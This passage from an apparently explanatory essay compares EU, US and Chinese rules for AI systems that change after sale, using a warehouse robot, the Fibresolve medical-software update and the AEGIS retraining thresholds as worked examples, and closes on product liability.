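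The ban is harder to apply to behaviour that nobody wrote down as a setting. For example, it is unclear whether a robot that learns to take blind corners more tightly has changed a "rule" in a way that could be hazardous. A strict reading would ban almost any new route, because a person might be standing on it, while a loose reading would let the robot learn anything that left its safeguards switched on. The Regulation gives no probability at which a change becomes unacceptable. The manufacturer's best answer is probably a safety filter, because one that slows the robot at every corner does so on new routes as well as old ones.

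The ban also goes further than the duty to assess foreseeable risks. If the robot later learns something dangerous that nobody could have foreseen, the manufacturer may have sold a robot that breaches section 1.2.1 even if its risk assessment was faultless.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Annex I, Part A, of the Regulation lists the products that carry the strictest assessment duties. They include both safety components and systems built into machines, if they ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to a European Parliament summary, third-party assessment is compulsory for both. If the system is built into a robot, the assessor examines only that system.

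The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and people disagree about whether it includes a model that learned during training but no longer changes. Intertek (2025) argues that it does. In its view, the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from how a model learned, whether or not it is still learning. Intertek sells testing and certification services, so it would benefit from this reading.

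The Regulation's wording favours the view that training alone does not make behaviour self-evolving. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If training were enough, every safety function based on machine learning would qualify, and the term "self-evolving" would add nothing. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess the "intended evolution" of such behaviour over the machine's life, which makes little sense for a model that never changes after sale.

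Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the list better. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or if existing risk assessment methods leave some uncertainty about a new technology. Both conditions seem to hold for a frozen camera model that detects people. Engineers can't inspect how it produces its results any more easily than they can with a model that is still learning, and the international standard for AI in safety functions was unfinished in spring 2026.

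The European Commission has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. In October, the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission plans to publish the complete guide by the end of the year, but it won't be legally binding.

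If frozen models count as self-evolving, the robot's manufacturer must have a notified body, an independent organisation that a public authority has approved for such assessments, assess its people detector. If they don't count, the manufacturer can generally assess the whole robot itself. A manufacturer that wrongly chose self-assessment might have to withdraw robots it had already sold, so paying for the outside assessment seems safer. The manufacturer could also avoid the question by using only the laser scanner and a conventional controller to stop the robot, because machine learning would then play no part in the safety function.

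### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act normally treats a high-risk system as new if its intended purpose changes or if another change may affect its compliance. A new system needs a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, the exception applies only if the provider determined the changes beforehand and the original conformity assessment covered them.

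The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

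For software that reads scans, the description might allow yearly retraining on images from new scanners. The methods might require each version to detect at least 93% of tumours in 1,000 scans it has never processed. The impact assessment might cover whether a version that becomes more accurate on images from new scanners could become less accurate on images from old ones.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, and about 31 of those plans reported all three recommended parts and a way of notifying users. Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspected unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may not have had a change in mind, and the FDA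 issued its final guidance only in December 2024, near the end of the second year studied.

One published update under such a plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors identify idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 uses only a CT scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

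*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The study had authors from the software's maker. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1. Of the 217 patients without the disease, version 2 correctly cleared 191 and version 1 cleared 188. The versions disagreed about ten patients, so version 2 must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. If the update had made no real difference to accuracy, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

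The plan allowed version 2 to be up to ten percentage points worse than version 1, as long as it still met the original minimum standards. Version 2 passed easily, since even at the pessimistic end of the 95% range it detected only 1.2 points fewer of the patients with the disease. But with a large enough test, a version that was nine points worse could also have passed. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, so neither was much help with milder disease.

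Fibresolve's developers built one planned version, tested it and replaced one locked model with another. The product did not learn in hospitals. The update therefore shows that a plan can work for an occasional, deliberate change, but provides little evidence about a product that changes every day.

### Turning a plan into decision rules

A plan also needs numerical thresholds for updating a model or rolling it back. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither the US nor the EU rules specify which results should trigger either step. Their system, AEGIS, uses explicit thresholds, and it rejected the retrained model after they corrupted a batch of hospital data. The table gives the main thresholds for software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The original model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases.

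| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The new model detects less than 65% of cases | Reject it |
| It detects at least 65%, but over 1.5 points less than the original | Send it for clinical review |
| It passes those checks, but the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 | Approve it with closer monitoring |
| It passes every check | Approve it |
| The drift score is above 0.90, or the model already in use performs too badly on new data | Raise an alarm about the model in use |

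The drift score is the share of monitored inputs, such as temperature or heart rate, whose values have shifted significantly. In one test, AEGIS received data from a second hospital in which 14 of the 34 inputs had shifted, giving a score of 0.41. AEGIS approved the new model with closer monitoring.

Monitoring often misses such a shift when the batches of data are small. Afdideh and colleagues drew 100 batches of each size from the second hospital. At the 0.30 threshold, AEGIS flagged none of the batches of 100 patients, 11% of the batches of 200, and all of the batches of 500. An intensive-care unit that admits ten patients a week would need almost a year to collect 500. AEGIS raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital, but with only 100 batches of each size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%.

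The rules can also produce odd results. A drift score of 0.80 is too high for closer monitoring and too low for an alarm, so a moderate shift seems to get more attention than a larger one. Afdideh and colleagues left this gap deliberately, to stop the system from switching back and forth between the two responses. In another test, one model detected 70.2% of cases and AEGIS sent it for clinical review, but AEGIS approved the next model, which detected 69.7%. AEGIS had raised an alarm about the model in use, and the comparison with the original apparently doesn't apply in that situation. Replacing a failing model quickly may be sensible, but a doctor should probably review that decision too.

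A version of AEGIS for outlining brain tumours shows how much can depend on one threshold. It compared each new model with the last approved one. After approving a model that scored 0.742 for matching the experts' outlines, it rejected the next five because they scored lower. Afdideh and colleagues calculated that if it had tolerated a drop of about 0.019, it would have approved all five, because each approval would have lowered the standard for the next. The score would have fallen to 0.698. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, and a regulator who approved the plan might not have recognised that such a small tolerance allowed it.

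AEGIS can't directly detect concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same inputs. If the warehouse starts packing glass in the brown boxes that used to hold towels, the robot needs a gentler grip, but the camera images don't change, so the drift score stays at zero. AEGIS might detect the change indirectly through a fall in performance on new data, but only after somebody had recorded the right answers. It also tests each input separately, so it can miss a change in how inputs occur together. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their thresholds as illustrative, and AEGIS has not yet governed a product in use.

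### Models that influence their own training data

A plan can also fail if a model's mistakes end up in the data that developers use to retrain and test it. Suppose doctors re-examine only the scans that a program flags. Out of 100 tumours, the program flags 90, and the hospital records the other ten patients as healthy. The next version, trained on those records, then learns to classify such tumours as healthy tissue. If it misses the same ten, a test against the hospital's records will wrongly show that it detects every tumour.

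Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. In this case, doctors could read a random sample of scans without knowing the program's answer.

The warehouse robot could also create a feedback loop. If its route model learns to avoid aisles where it often has to stop for people, the robot will collect fewer images of people for training the next people detector. Article 15(4) doesn't bind the robot's manufacturer directly, but the AI requirements that the European Union's 2026 amendment is due to add to the Machinery Regulation should reflect it.

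### Changes that nobody planned

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, object that a plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer anticipates when it applies, and that changes to innovative AI are often impossible to anticipate. They add that US experience shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. A diagnostic model that learns continuously, or an agent that consults a growing medical database, may change in ways that the manufacturer could not list in advance.

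In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of EU medical-device law that would add change control plans. Freyer and colleagues regard such plans as already permitted under the AI Act, whereas Afdideh and colleagues find no EU equivalent of the US pathway. These views are partly compatible, because the AI Act exempts planned changes from its own reassessment, but medical-device law also applies and may still require a new assessment for the same change. Freyer and colleagues report that the resulting cost often leads manufacturers to sell a static model.

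For products that don't fit the ordinary rules, the reform offers regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers and authorities test a product together under agreed conditions. A hospital could try a continuously learning model while the authority observed how it changed. This would help the manufacturer find out which changes to expect and write them into a plan. But a sandbox covers one project for a limited period, so it doesn't allow the manufacturer to sell the model to every hospital. Freyer and colleagues welcome both measures but conclude that the reform still doesn't settle how to regulate open-ended learning. They want the authorities to define what evidence and monitoring a change outside the plan requires, and when it should lead to a new assessment.

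A regulator could partly answer the objection by approving limits on results instead of a list of changes. A plan might permit any retraining that keeps the detection rate above 93% in every age group. This would cover unforeseen changes, but it would not catch harms that nobody had thought to test for. For example, the prostate program that recognised cancer but marked too little of the diseased area could have passed such a test. If nobody has considered a change or its possible harms, delaying it for a fresh review seems reasonable, although the old model may keep getting worse in the meantime.

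### Reassessing a product after a change

EU machinery law requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it defines the term narrowly. The modification must be a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

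If the warehouse fitted a longer arm to the robot and had to connect new sensors to the safety controller, that would probably count. If the robot taught itself to take shortcuts and the manufacturer could solve the problem by lowering its speed, that probably wouldn't count, even though the risk had increased. Most of the dangerous behaviour that robots learn will therefore fall under the ban in section 1.2.1 and not lead to a new assessment. The definition also excludes changes the manufacturer planned, so those changes have a kind of advance approval. But if the manufacturer assesses its own robot, it may be the only one to have examined the plan.

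China is stricter with medical software. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) explains that an algorithm must stay locked while a device is in use, so that identical inputs always give the same result. If the manufacturer changes the algorithm itself, it normally needs a new review by the regulator. If it only retrains the model on more data, it needs a review when the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. Otherwise it can manage the update through its own quality system.

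Locking makes the product easier to check, but the rule for retraining gives manufacturers a reason to run small tests. A smaller test makes it easier to avoid a review, unless the regulator insists on a minimum size. Suppose an update lowers the detection rate from 90% to 85%. A manufacturer that tests each version on a separate group of 100 patients with the disease has about a four-in-five chance of finding no significant difference. It would need about 700 patients per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Fibresolve's plan discouraged small tests, because the maker had to show that the new version was not much worse, which is harder with fewer patients.

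Reassessment can also discourage improvements. Under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A maker of scan-reading software could therefore have a financial reason not to improve a weak model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

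### The warehouse robot under each approach

The table applies the three approaches to four changes. The US and Chinese medical rules do not cover warehouse robots, so the last two columns show what would happen if a regulator adopted similar rules for these robots.

| Change | EU ban on dangerous changes | Plan approved in advance, as in the US | Locking and reassessment, as in China |
|---|---|---|---|
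| The robot learns to grip wet boxes more gently | Allowed if it cannot affect a safety limit | Easy to include, with a limit on gripping force | Not allowed during use |
| The robot learns to cut blind corners | Forbidden if it could lead to a collision | The plan could allow new routes but set a maximum speed at corners | Not allowed during use |
| The manufacturer retrains the people detector on winter coats | Allowed if the robot still meets the safety requirements | Well suited, because winter is foreseeable | New review if performance changes significantly |
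| A furniture store buys the robot and uses it among customers | Not covered, because the robot itself has not changed | Outside the plan | Probably a new review, because the intended use has changed |

The furniture store example shows a gap in the machinery rules. Moving the robot to a shop doesn't alter the machine, so the move wouldn't count as a substantial modification and wouldn't require a new assessment. Under the AI Act, the new purpose alone would require one.

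Reassessing every new version is impractical for a fleet that learns on its own. If each of the 500 robots changed its grasping model weekly, the fleet would produce 26,000 versions a year. A plan could cover all of them if it limited the gripping force and kept the grasping model separate from the stop function. For the people detector, an approved plan for occasional retraining would suit the manufacturer better than the ban alone, because someone outside the company would have examined the tests before the first update.

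### Who pays for what a robot learns

A robot can hurt someone even if every change complied with the rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products, including robots and software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must also consider how any ability to keep learning affects it.

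The 1985 directive let a manufacturer avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new Directive, which replaces it, keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The robot's manufacturer would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that its robots were safe when they left the factory and only later learned to cut corners by themselves.

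The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence might succeed for a novel failure, but it is unlikely to succeed when a robot rewarded for speed cuts corners, because any engineer could expect that.

An injured worker may still struggle to prove what the robot had learned. The Directive generally allows three years to bring a claim, but the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to keep data on safety-related decisions for only one year, and solely to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. A worker who sued after fourteen months might find the data gone. Keeping it longer could also help the manufacturer. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one that the worker has shown to be likely,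 and a manufacturer without records would struggle to rebut that presumption.
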